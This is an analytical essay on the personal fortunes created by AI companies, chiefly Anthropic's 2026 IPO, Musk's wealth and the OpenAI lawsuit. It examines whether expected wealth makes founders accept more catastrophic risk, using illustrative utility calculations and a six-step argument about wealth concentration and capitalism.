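# Personal gain from transformative AI and the critique of unchecked capitalism

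## The concern and the background it needs

A few people control the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of them could become richer than anyone in history. Critics worry that people who expect a fortune from a technology may take risks with it that they would otherwise refuse, while the rest of the world bears most of the danger. They also worry that the fortunes may last and give their owners power over everyone else. Many of these critics blame capitalism, or at least capitalism with too few limits. Others doubt that a different economic system would handle such a powerful technology any better.

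Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is the most striking case so far. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI, in which he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Ten months later the company went public. At the offering price, Amodei and his six co-founders each held shares worth about $19.9 billion, as Fore reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026). All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. Amodei has also called for a progressive tax, either general or aimed at the outsize profits of AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). It would be too easy to call this hypocrisy, since one of the people with most to gain agrees with much of the criticism.

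Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defines a related term, "powerful AI", by ability rather than effects. He pictures a country of perhaps 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. In January 2026 he thought powerful AI might be one or two years away, or considerably further. He cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person about four hours, succeeding half the time. By December that figure was out of date, and the leading models often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The economy has not yet changed on anything like the scale of the industrial revolution, so transformative AI remains a forecast, though investors have already put a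 price on it.

### Wealth without profit

A share gives its owner a claim on part of whatever a company turns out to be worth, and usually a vote. Its price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn, so shareholders can grow very rich before the company has earned anything.

Funding rounds set a private company's valuation. Investors negotiate a price per share for a batch of new shares, and that price multiplied by the total number of shares is the valuation. If an investor pays $1 billion for 1% of a company, the valuation is $100 billion. The $1 billion goes to the company. Existing shareholders receive no money, but each of their shares is now priced higher. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, Anthropic's valuation rose from $4.1 billion in spring 2023 to a reported $350 billion in January 2026.

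Employees often receive options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed today. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91. Someone with 10,000 such options could pay $29,100 and receive shares worth $830,000 at the $83 that Anthropic charged the public. Options appeal to people who join early because they cost little if the company fails and are worth a great deal if it succeeds.

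In a listing, or initial public offering (IPO), a company sells its shares on a stock exchange for the first time. In the United States, the company must first file a long description of its business and finances, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic (2026) announced a confidential draft on 1 June, the public version followed on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier IPO, and Anthropic became the first major AI laboratory to list, as ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted.

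From then on anyone could track the fortunes. Shares opened at $111.50 on the first day, fell to $75.61 three trading days later (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*), and closed at $91.88 on 4 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*). Without the employee doing anything, a holding of 10,000 shares went from $1,115,000 to $756,100 to $918,800 within about two weeks.

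That employee could not have turned most of it into cash either. Fore reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and a further 35% only after the company published its results for 2026. A founder who tried to sell billions of dollars' worth at once would drive the price down. Owners can still borrow against their shares or give them away. Headline valuations also deserve some caution. Cameron gives a valuation of $1.27 trillion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, but the usual figure is $1.5 trillion at the lower price of $83. The two valuations must be based on different numbers of shares, perhaps because one includes unexercised options.

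Whether Anthropic makes a profit depends on the measure. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and made an operating loss (revenue minus the costs of running the business) of $693 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Excluding share-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts, it made a profit of $1.6 billion. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, one of the largest that any company has recorded over half a year. Of this, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, its shares rose and so did the value of what it owed the lenders, which accountants record as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the business profitable based on the $3.9 billion of cash it generated in those months.

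OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a clearer case of wealth without profit. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, yet still prepared for a listing at a valuation of $1 trillion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. A company with such losses needs investors to keep believing in it, and by December some had begun to hesitate. Landymore (2026) describes OpenAI's trouble completing a $20 billion funding round in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

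Sceptics think that much of this wealth will never arrive. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school whom Cameron quotes, said that Anthropic must now "grow into a valuation that assumes it wins at absolutely everything". If the sceptics are right, there is much less reason to worry about lasting fortunes. Concern about reckless decisions weakens much less, because the prospect of wealth can sway people even if the wealth never comes. It may even sway them more while their fortune still depends on investors' expectations.

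### Votes, nonprofits and public benefit corporations

Whoever controls an AI company can decide what it builds, releases and spends. In the simplest kind of company, every share carries one vote, so secure control requires owning about half the shares. Many technology companies remove this requirement by issuing several classes of share with different voting rights. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

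Anthropic has five classes of stock. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally and no claim on the company's money. A trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects most of the directors. Lichtenberg points out that under these rules a founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say over the controlling vote. A pledge to donate therefore reduces a founder's personal gain but not this voting power. Amodei has admitted to some discomfort about power, which he said in a February interview had concentrated in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, 2026).

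Two other legal forms are meant to limit private gain. One is the nonprofit, which has no shareholders. It can pay salaries, sometimes high ones, but any surplus must go to its stated purpose, so nobody can get rich by owning part of it. Nonprofits have difficulty raising billions because investors who put in that much generally want a share of the proceeds. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later moved its commercial work into a company that could offer investors a share.

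A public benefit corporation has shareholders and can make profits like any other company, but its directors are also legally required to consider a public purpose. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form does not limit what shareholders can earn, and the founders' fortunes all come from Anthropic.

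### The argument in six steps

With these terms in hand, the concern becomes an argument whose parts one can examine separately:

1. A few people who control AI companies stand to gain enormously from them.
2. The prospect of that gain distorts their decisions about risk.
3. The wealth stays concentrated instead of spreading through the population.
4. Concentrated wealth turns into political power.
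5. The economic system produces these results, or fails to prevent them.
6. The gains should therefore be disclosed, limited, or both.

The first premise is the easiest to check. Listed companies have to publish who owns what. Outsiders depend on leaks and estimates for private companies, but people seldom dispute the rough size of the stakes.

Premise 2 is also a factual claim, but it is much harder to test, because one would need to know what the same people would have decided with nothing to gain. Quartz took Amodei's own essay to imply that the prize is too attractive for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow down. That reading fits premise 2, but it fits equally well with companies racing because their rivals do, in which case the founders' personal gain hardly matters. Anthropic's S-1 is similarly ambiguous. Its account of the risks runs to about 94 pages and mentions risks to human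 existence, which one would not expect from people whose judgement was distorted by money. Mowshowitz, though, finds that the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal business. Amodei responds to such suspicions by saying that warning about risks runs against the company's commercial interest. Premise 2 also involves a value judgement, because calling a decision distorted requires some view of how much risk would have been acceptable.

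Premise 3 is a forecast, so nobody can settle it in advance, but earlier technologies, tax rates and the strength of competition all provide evidence about it. A stock market listing spreads the gains somewhat. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, notes that Americans could soon own some of Anthropic through index funds, including those in their 401(k) retirement accounts. But these gains would go mostly to people who already have savings to invest, in proportion to how much they have.

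Researchers can study premise 4 by following donations, lobbying and the laws that result. Amodei accepts a version of it. The economist Paul Krugman goes further and connects premises 3 and 4 in a cycle. He argues in *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing* that low taxes let huge fortunes grow, and that their owners use their growing power to win policies still more favourable to them. If he is right, the remedy gets harder to pass each year that people wait for better evidence.

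Premise 5 mixes fact and judgement more than the other premises do. Research could answer some of it, at least in principle. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Robber Barons*, a 1998 essay by the economist Brad DeLong, asks whether economies that are friendlier to billionaires grow faster or slower, and whether a country can curb corruption without also slowing growth. But saying that a system "fails to prevent" something implies that it ought to prevent it, and critics disagree about what an economic system is for. The premise also requires a comparison with other systems, since the head of a state laboratory might own no shares and still cut corners for rank or national prestige.

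The conclusion depends on values, so people who agree on every fact may still disagree about how to weigh safety and equality against property, privacy and the reward that founders deserve. Disclosure and limits are also not the only remedies. A commentary from the Harvard Kennedy School compares today's technology magnates to the robber barons of the nineteenth century and recommends antitrust cases, which target the monopoly rather than the owner's fortune.

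A person can consistently accept some of these premises and reject others. An economist who expects competition to erode AI companies' profits will doubt premises 3 and 4, but may still fear what founders do in the meantime. Someone else may trust the founders' judgement about risk completely and still think that no private person should have a trillion dollars. Many people who favour markets would tax large fortunes heavily without accepting that capitalism is at fault.

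The case for disclosure depends on much less of the argument than the case for limits does. It requires only premise 1 and the possibility that premise 2 is true. Judges and officials in many countries declare their financial interests without being accused of anything, because the rule exists to cover interests that could sway them. Justifying a limit on gains requires showing that the distortion or the political power is real and serious, that the limit would reduce it, and that the benefit outweighs any investment or effort the limit discourages. Disclosure would also help settle some of that dispute, since outsiders can hardly judge whether a private interest influenced a decision if they don't know the interest exists.

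## Who gains, how much, and who is in control

Checking the first premise, that a few people who control AI companies stand to gain enormously, requires a definition of gain. Personal gain means wealth, income or some other private advantage that goes to an individual. It includes salary and shares, as well as a loan on unusually easy terms or a contract for a business the person owns on the side.

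A company's profit is separate from personal gain. Anthropic's founders grew much richer while the company was making a net loss, and if a charity owns a profitable company, the profit may make nobody rich. Control is separate from both, as with the founders' Class F share.

Fame and influence are harder to separate from gain. In September 2026 Amodei went to the White House for a meeting about AI, and such access lets people sway other people's decisions. Some founders may care more about this than about money. But nobody can tax fame or give it to charity, and defining gain to include it would make the premise true of almost everyone in the field. A safety researcher with a modest salary and a large following would count as profiting from AI. It seems better to treat fame and influence as additional motives that could distort decisions even if a law removed the money.

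### Four combinations of gain and control

People can have gain and control together, one without the other, or neither.

Anthropic's seven co-founders both gain personally from AI and control their company. They own nearly equal stakes, and each has one vote in the entity that holds the controlling share, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. Elon Musk also has both wealth from AI and control. He runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, which took over his AI company, xAI, in early 2026. One could add Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold most of the votes there. On 1 December 2026 Forbes put Page at $244 billion, Brin at $225 billion and Zuckerberg at $218 billion, according to InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026).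 Most of that wealth came from advertising, though, so only part of it is a gain from AI.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the usual example of control without much equity. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in the company, unlike its president, Greg Brockman, who has a large stake. Such control can be fragile. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors are a purer example of control without equity, because they have no financial interest in the company.

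Outside investors have gained more than Anthropic's founders without getting control. At $85 a share, Amazon and Google together held about $316 billion of Anthropic, compared with $142 billion for the seven founders, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (2026). Some of the two companies' stock probably has no votes, since Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as mainly strategic business partners, which fits both. Amazon's gain reaches individuals only through Amazon's own shares, and so partly reaches Jeff Bezos, its founder. Investment firms have also gained. Iconiq has put more than $6 billion into Anthropic since 2025 and holds a stake worth more than $26 billion, but no venture firm owns more than 5% of the company.

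Anthropic's employees also stand to gain financially but have little control, although they get a special class of stock that lets them vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trustees. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding, and people often call him a co-founder, but he has no say over the founders' controlling share. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of his stake. If it matches the other co-founders', he stands to gain as much as they do while having much less power over the company.

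Most people have neither gain nor control. They may benefit from AI as users, or own a small stake in AI companies through a pension, but they have no say in what the companies build. In October 2026 Musk pledged to give every child in America a share of his SpaceX stock, which would give them a small gain but no control.

### One founder's stake

Anthropic's seven founders held similar stakes. Dario Amodei owned 240,637,980 shares on 30 September 2026, according to the S-1 ownership table reproduced in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The other six owned between 232 million and 244 million each.

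Anthropic's filing did not give the total number of shares, so Lichtenberg calculated it from the shares the company had put into its new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The company described those 846.8 million shares as 5% of the total at the end of June. That made the total about 16.9 billion, and Amodei's 240.6 million shares were 1.4% of it.

Anthropic's share price has moved a good deal. Investors paid $589.01 per share in the last private funding round, in spring 2026. The company split its common stock ten for one in September, making the equivalent price $58.90. The price then changed every few seconds as the shares traded on the stock exchange.

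| Date | Price per share | Value of Amodei's stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2026, private round | $58.90 | $14.2 billion |
| 18 November, offering price | $83.00 | $20.0 billion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $26.5 billion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $23.1 billion |
| 24 November, lowest price | $75.61 | $17.9 billion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $19.4 billion |
| 4 December, close | $91.88 | $21.8 billion |

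Each founder sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering, for about $280 million, so the rows from 19 November onwards use 237.3 million shares. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing holders would sell a total of 23.6 million shares, so the seven founders made practically all of those sales. The values in the table are slightly too high because they include 2.2 million options that Amodei would have to pay to exercise, and they are before tax.

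Amodei's salary rose to $1.4 million in July 2026, according to Gerut. A one-dollar change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of his stake by $237 million, or about 170 years of that salary. If money affects his decisions, it must do so almost entirely through his shares.

Headlines valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it priced its shares and at $1.3 trillion after the shares had risen because the two figures use different share counts. Shares outstanding are those that exist today. A fully diluted count adds the shares that would exist if employees exercised all their options and received all their promised stock, and if lenders converted their notes. The $1.5 trillion in Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) implies about 18 billion shares, so it must be fully diluted. The $1.3 trillion in Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at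 $1.3tn valuation* (2026) implies only about 13 billion, so it must use shares outstanding. By that smaller count, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 per share.

The difference has confused careful readers as well as headline writers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, found press valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion on one day in November, all based on the same proposed price range. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, compares a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the offering with $1.175 trillion the day after trading began. The shares were trading at about $88, above the offering price, but a reader would conclude from this comparison that Anthropic had lost more than a fifth of its value.

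The total also grew when Anthropic (2026) closed the offering at 1.127 billion shares, nearly all of them new, and sold more in a private placement. After that, Amodei owned about 1.3% of the fully diluted shares, or 1.8% of those outstanding. His wealth in dollars is the same by either measure because it depends only on his own shares and their price.

### The fortunes of Anthropic's staff

The listing also made an unusually large number of employees rich. At the offering price, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff, excluding the founders, had an average of more than $44 million each, and 598 of them had at least $100 million. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, takes the second figure from Hill, a firm that invests in private companies. Both figures are estimates, because companies must publish the holdings of directors, top executives and large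 owners but not ordinary staff.

Individual gains vary widely around the $44 million average, depending mostly on when people joined. Smith quotes a breakdown by Andrew Benson, who assumed that Anthropic would list at $2 trillion, or about $118 a share. The last column of the table scales Benson's figures down to the actual offering price of $83. The scaling is rough, but the cost of exercising options is low enough to make little difference.

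| Year of hiring | Number of people | Each, at $2 trillion | Each, at $83 a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 or earlier | 300–500 | $110–400 million | $77–280 million |
| 2024 | 440–640 | $200–300 million | $140–210 million |
| 2025 | about 1,360 | $70–95 million | $49–67 million |
| 2026 | about 3,000 | $10–20 million | $7–14 million |

On these figures, the people hired by the end of 2024 make up less than a fifth of the staff but hold between half and two-thirds of the employees' stock. Even so, someone who joined in 2026 could expect to become a multimillionaire. Smith points out that early employees of successful start-ups have often made hundreds of millions of dollars, but that there were normally only a few of them.

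Fore puts the combined wealth of founders and staff at $433 billion at the close of the first day, and at closer to $350 billion after the shares had fallen to about $88. The two estimates probably count different things, because a fall from $97.17 to $88 is about 9%, which would leave $392 billion. The financier Steve Rattner calculated that $433 billion was more than the poorest third of Americans own together. This partly reflects how little wealth that third has, since many of its households have debts almost as large as their assets.

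### Musk's fortune

Musk is far richer than anyone at Anthropic. He had roughly $700 billion in January 2026, and he became the first person to have more than $1 trillion when SpaceX went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. He lost that status in less than two weeks, as Compton reports in *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune* (2026). By late July his fortune had dropped from $1.45 trillion to less than $700 billion, according to Hullinger's *Musk’s wealth sinks as SpaceX shares slide* (2026).

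Musk was a trillionaire again by early October. Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, calculated that he could give $90 to everyone on Earth and still be the richest person alive. He lost another $113 billion in the two days after the November midterm elections. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The nail that sticks out gets hammered first*, attributes the loss to investors' fear that a Democratic Congress would investigate him and to a general sell-off of AI shares. On 1 December, Forbes put Musk at $890 billion, a record $513 billion ahead of Bezos in second place. *BBI* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reported that Bloomberg's index had him above $900 billion two days later.

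Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, lost $44 billion in a month as its shares fell 25%. He dropped out of Forbes's top ten, with a fortune of $133 billion.

It is hard to tell how much of Musk's wealth comes from AI. SpaceX's most consistently profitable business is satellites, and Tesla still sells cars. Investors presumably hope that both companies will earn a great deal from AI and robots, but each company's share price reflects everything it does. Almost all of the wealth that Anthropic's founders hold in their company comes from AI, since the company does nothing else.

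### Fortunes as a share of GDP

To allow for inflation and growth when comparing fortunes across a century, Amodei measures them against gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. John D. Rockefeller, the oil magnate and richest American of the late-nineteenth-century Gilded Age, had a fortune equal to about 2% of US GDP. The same share of today's economy would be $600 billion, which implies a GDP of $30 trillion. By this measure, Musk had passed Rockefeller by January 2026, with 2.3%. He reached 4.8% at his peak and had about 3% in early December. An Anthropic founder with $21.8 billion has less than 0.1%.

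Amodei concedes in a footnote that the comparison mixes a stock, the wealth a person has built up over many years, with a flow, what a country produces in one year. Musk's fortune equals 3% of GDP but well below 1% of the country's wealth, because American households own several times a year's GDP. Amodei still defends the ratio as a reasonable benchmark, since GDP is easier to measure than national wealth and a person's income varies too much from year to year.

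The measure has other weaknesses that he doesn't discuss. Tesla and SpaceX sell to the whole world, so comparing Musk's wealth with the American economy alone makes it look larger. Musk's ratio also fell by half in the summer of 2026 while the economy barely changed. Perhaps most importantly, the ratio covers only one person. At the first day's close, Anthropic's founders and staff together had wealth equal to about 1.4% of GDP, although none of them is individually close to Rockefeller. Wealth could become more concentrated in a small class even as the richest person's share fell.

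The ratio of a fortune to GDP is still more useful than its size in dollars, especially if AI speeds up growth. Amodei considers a world in which GDP grows by 10–20% a year. At 15%, the economy would double in five years, and a fortune that stayed at $1 trillion would fall from 3.3% of GDP to 1.7%.

In that world, Amodei thinks AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps other businesses that use AI could each take in about $3 trillion a year. He estimates that the world spends $60 trillion a year on labour. If a company's AI did a quarter of that work, worth $15 trillion, for a fifth of what people would charge, the company would take in $3 trillion. He then assumes that investors would value such a company at ten times its revenue, or $30 trillion, and concludes that some personal fortunes would be "well into the trillions".

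Each of these numbers is an assumption. Three trillion dollars is about 90 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. Ten times revenue is a high price for a company that has finished growing, and investors would pay it only if much of the revenue were profit. Amodei describes the scenario as not too much of a stretch if powerful AI arrives, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast.

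The last step also depends on who owns the company. If Anthropic were worth $30 trillion and issued no more shares, a founder with 1.3% would have about $390 billion, or about $78 billion after giving away 80%. Having $1 trillion would require more than 3.3% of the company, and a person with 10% would have $3 trillion. Fortunes of that size therefore require ownership as concentrated as Musk's, so Anthropic's success would probably not make its founders trillionaires.

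### Hard cases

The definition of personal gain is harder to apply when owners promise to give their money away. At the price on 4 December, Amodei's stake is worth $21.8 billion, and he would have about $4.4 billion left after donating 80% of it. His pledge is not legally binding, so he still owns the full amount. But $4.4 billion may be a better guess at what he expects to keep, which probably matters more for how money affects his decisions. Even that is more than most people could spend in a lifetime, so the pledge may weaken his financial incentive by less than 80%.

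Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares, a small part of his stake, into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money should go. He can no longer spend these shares on himself, so they are not personal gain, but he still votes them.

A chief executive with no shares in the company can profit through outside investments instead. Suppose the head of an AI company owns 10% of a firm that builds data centres, and the AI company signs a contract that raises the firm's value by $5 billion. The executive's stake is then worth $500 million more. This may be more worrying than owning shares in the AI company, because the executive could gain when the company overpays the firm, while a founder with a large stake in the company would lose money. Altman has many outside investments, so his place among those with control and little gain is provisional.

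Some fortunes exist only at today's share price. Counting only the cash that owners have taken out would avoid this problem, but it would put each Anthropic founder's gain from the offering at $280 million and ignore about 99% of the stake. Market prices are better if the date is given, and the right date depends on the question. To judge whether money swayed a decision, one needs the price when the person made it, because that is what they stood to gain or lose. For judging lasting power, a low price over several years would be a safer guide than a brief peak. Musk passes that harder test so far, because in late July he was still by far the richest person in the world after losing more than half his fortune.

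Some gains depend on goals that have not yet been met. Before the listing, SpaceX awarded Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he receives only if the company reaches certain market values and meets other goals. One award requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space. Together the awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion, according to Gerut. Musk may never receive any of it, but the awards already give him a financial reason to put AI data centres in orbit.

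## Whether the prospect of wealth distorts decisions about risk

The owners of an AI company get a large part of the benefit if it succeeds, but each suffers only one person's share of the harm if it causes a catastrophe. People who had no say suffer the rest, which economists call an externality. The second premise is that someone in the owners' position will accept more risk than the public would.

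The prospect of wealth could distort decisions about risk in two ways. An owner could see the danger clearly and decide that the money is worth it. Or the money could affect what the owner believes, so that someone with $20 billion at stake sincerely thinks the danger is smaller than it is. Share sales offer a rough way to tell these apart, because owners who see the danger have a reason to sell, while owners who have fooled themselves will keep their shares.

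### How much danger a fortune is worth

Imagine one person deciding whether an AI project should go ahead. Success would add g to the person's utility, which is the economist's measure of how well off someone is. Catastrophe would subtract D. If the probability of catastrophe is p, going ahead is worth (1 − p)g − pD on average, and this is positive as long as

p < g / (g + D).

A numerical estimate depends on how much utility money brings. A common assumption is that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling adds the same amount (0.69) whether a person starts with $10,000 or $10 billion. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that D is 5 for everybody.

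An owner whose fortune would grow from $1 billion to $30 billion gains 3.4, the logarithm of 30, and would accept a probability of catastrophe of up to 3.4/8.4, or 40%. A citizen whose income would rise by 1% gains 0.01 and would accept up to 0.2%. The owner tolerates 200 times as much risk, although both value money and their own lives in the same way. Once the owner has $30 billion, a rise to $60 billion is worth only 0.69, and the acceptable risk falls to 12%.

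Founders more often face a less stark choice, such as whether to delay a release for more testing. Suppose that a delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but would also lower the owner's chance of making the $30 billion by 1 point. For the owner, the expected benefit of the delay is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 and the expected loss is 0.01 × 3.4 = 0.034, about seven times as large, so the owner should refuse it. For the citizen, the benefit is also 0.005 but the loss is only 0.0001, so the citizen should want the delay.

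A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the owners. The formula accounts for this, since D is the owner's own loss, but 5 is too low a value. With logarithmic utility, losing 5 units is equivalent to having one's wealth divided by 148. A billionaire would still have $6.7 million, and most billionaires would surely prefer that to death.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, gives a better figure. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and estimates of what people will pay to avoid small risks of dying put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or six times as much. With logarithmic utility, this makes D equal to 6 for the average American and higher for anyone richer. An owner who spends 4% of $1 billion each year consumes 1,000 times the average, which raises D to 12.9 and cuts the risk the owner would accept from 40% to 21%. The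 objection therefore has some force, but the owner would still accept over 100 times the citizen's risk.

This argument is much weaker for disasters that the owner would survive. If failure meant losing half of the original $1 billion while strangers lost their jobs or their lives, the owner would lose 0.69 units of utility and accept an 83% chance of failure. The rich would probably escape many of the harms that people fear from AI, such as large cyberattacks or mass unemployment.

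### When more money stops mattering

The assumption about utility matters more than the value of D. Many economists think that the value of an extra dollar falls faster as people get richer than logarithmic utility implies. They measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. With a coefficient of 2, utility has a ceiling, and anyone with $1 billion is very close to it. The table shows the formula's results for the same three people. The last two columns use Jones's value of life and assume that owners spend 4% of their wealth a year.

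| Highest acceptable risk | Logarithmic, D = 5 | Logarithmic, D rising with wealth | Risk aversion of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner, $1 billion to $30 billion | 40% | 21% | 0.014% |
| Owner, $30 billion to $60 billion | 12% | 4% | 0.0002% |
| Citizen, income up 1% | 0.2% | 0.17% | 0.16% |

In the last column, contrary to the argument, the citizen accepts about 12 times as much risk as the owner who would gain $29 billion, because that owner has almost nothing left to want and a very comfortable life to lose. Jones also argues that the poor should be more willing than the rich to gamble for higher living standards.

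The premise therefore holds only if the very rich keep caring about more money. Many of them seem to, since they work hard for sums they could never spend. They may want rank or influence, which more money can keep buying after it stops adding to their comfort. Or they may want to give the money away. Twice as much money can buy nearly twice as many malaria nets, so a founder who has promised 80% to charity may value the next billion more than one who plans to spend it. But a generous founder would presumably also care about other people dying, which would lower the risk they would accept. For the logarithmic owner in the first column, making D ten times as large lowers the acceptable risk from 40% to 6%.

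Jones mainly studies the trade-off for society as a whole. In his simplest model, each year of running an advanced AI makes everyone 10% richer and has a 1% chance of ending humanity. He says he made up the risk figures. Because the growth rate is ten times the risk, society should keep running the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop at once, because a year of life is already worth more than five times a year's consumption. With a risk aversion of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

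Nobody in this model gets rich at anyone else's expense, which makes it useful for testing the claim about owners. In the formula above, with D at 5, a citizen who expected to become 55 times richer would accept a 44% risk, slightly more than the owner whose wealth would grow from $1 billion to $30 billion. The owner and the citizen disagreed earlier because the owner expected a thirtyfold gain and the citizen expected a gain of 1%. The second premise therefore depends heavily on the third, that the wealth stays concentrated. If transformative AI made everyone much richer, founders might be taking roughly the risks that the public would choose for itself, though they would still be doing so without asking the public.

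### Brockman's journal

The most direct evidence of what founders want comes from a lawsuit that Musk brought in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, accused them of abandoning the nonprofit's mission and profiting from it. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

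Musk's lawyers relied heavily on a journal that Brockman kept in 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to turn part of OpenAI into a business. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the entries the judge cited in sending the case to trial. That September, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In November, he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman wrote afterwards that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". A few days later, he wrote that it would be nice to be "making the billions".

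Brockman has since made far more than he asked for. On 4 May 2026 he told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put in no money of his own (Newsday, 2026). The stake was about 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had not given the nonprofit everything beyond the first billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). Brockman testified that his financial interests still came second to OpenAI's mission, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. The nonprofit received a 26% stake in October 2025, which Quartz (2026) puts at about $130 billion at the time, and its value later rose to about $200 billion.

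Brockman's private journal is better evidence of motive than testimony in front of a jury, and it leaves little doubt that he wanted to be very rich. It is weaker evidence that the money changed what he did, because the same entry is about escaping from Musk and mentions freedom to choose alongside the economics. By 2017 the founders in general had concluded that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had supported one too, and Altman, who says he owns no stake, went on to lead the resulting company. Since people with such different financial interests seem to have wanted a for-profit arm, it is hard to attribute the decision to any one person's financial interest.

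Musk's part in the story has more to do with control. WMOT reports that he wanted control of OpenAI in 2017 and left its board in 2018 after the others refused. Money was also a factor, since he thought his share of the for-profit venture should reflect his role as the biggest backer, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He later started xAI, and OpenAI's lawyers called his lawsuit an attempt to hurt a competitor. But he asked for the damages to go to the nonprofit rather than himself.

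In its prospectus, SpaceX calls the Mars and data-centre goals attached to Elon Musk's share awards "improbable". Fortune (2026) concludes that the awards may matter to him less for the payout than for the control they give him over the company. That would be more control than he got from the share options Tesla granted him in 2018.

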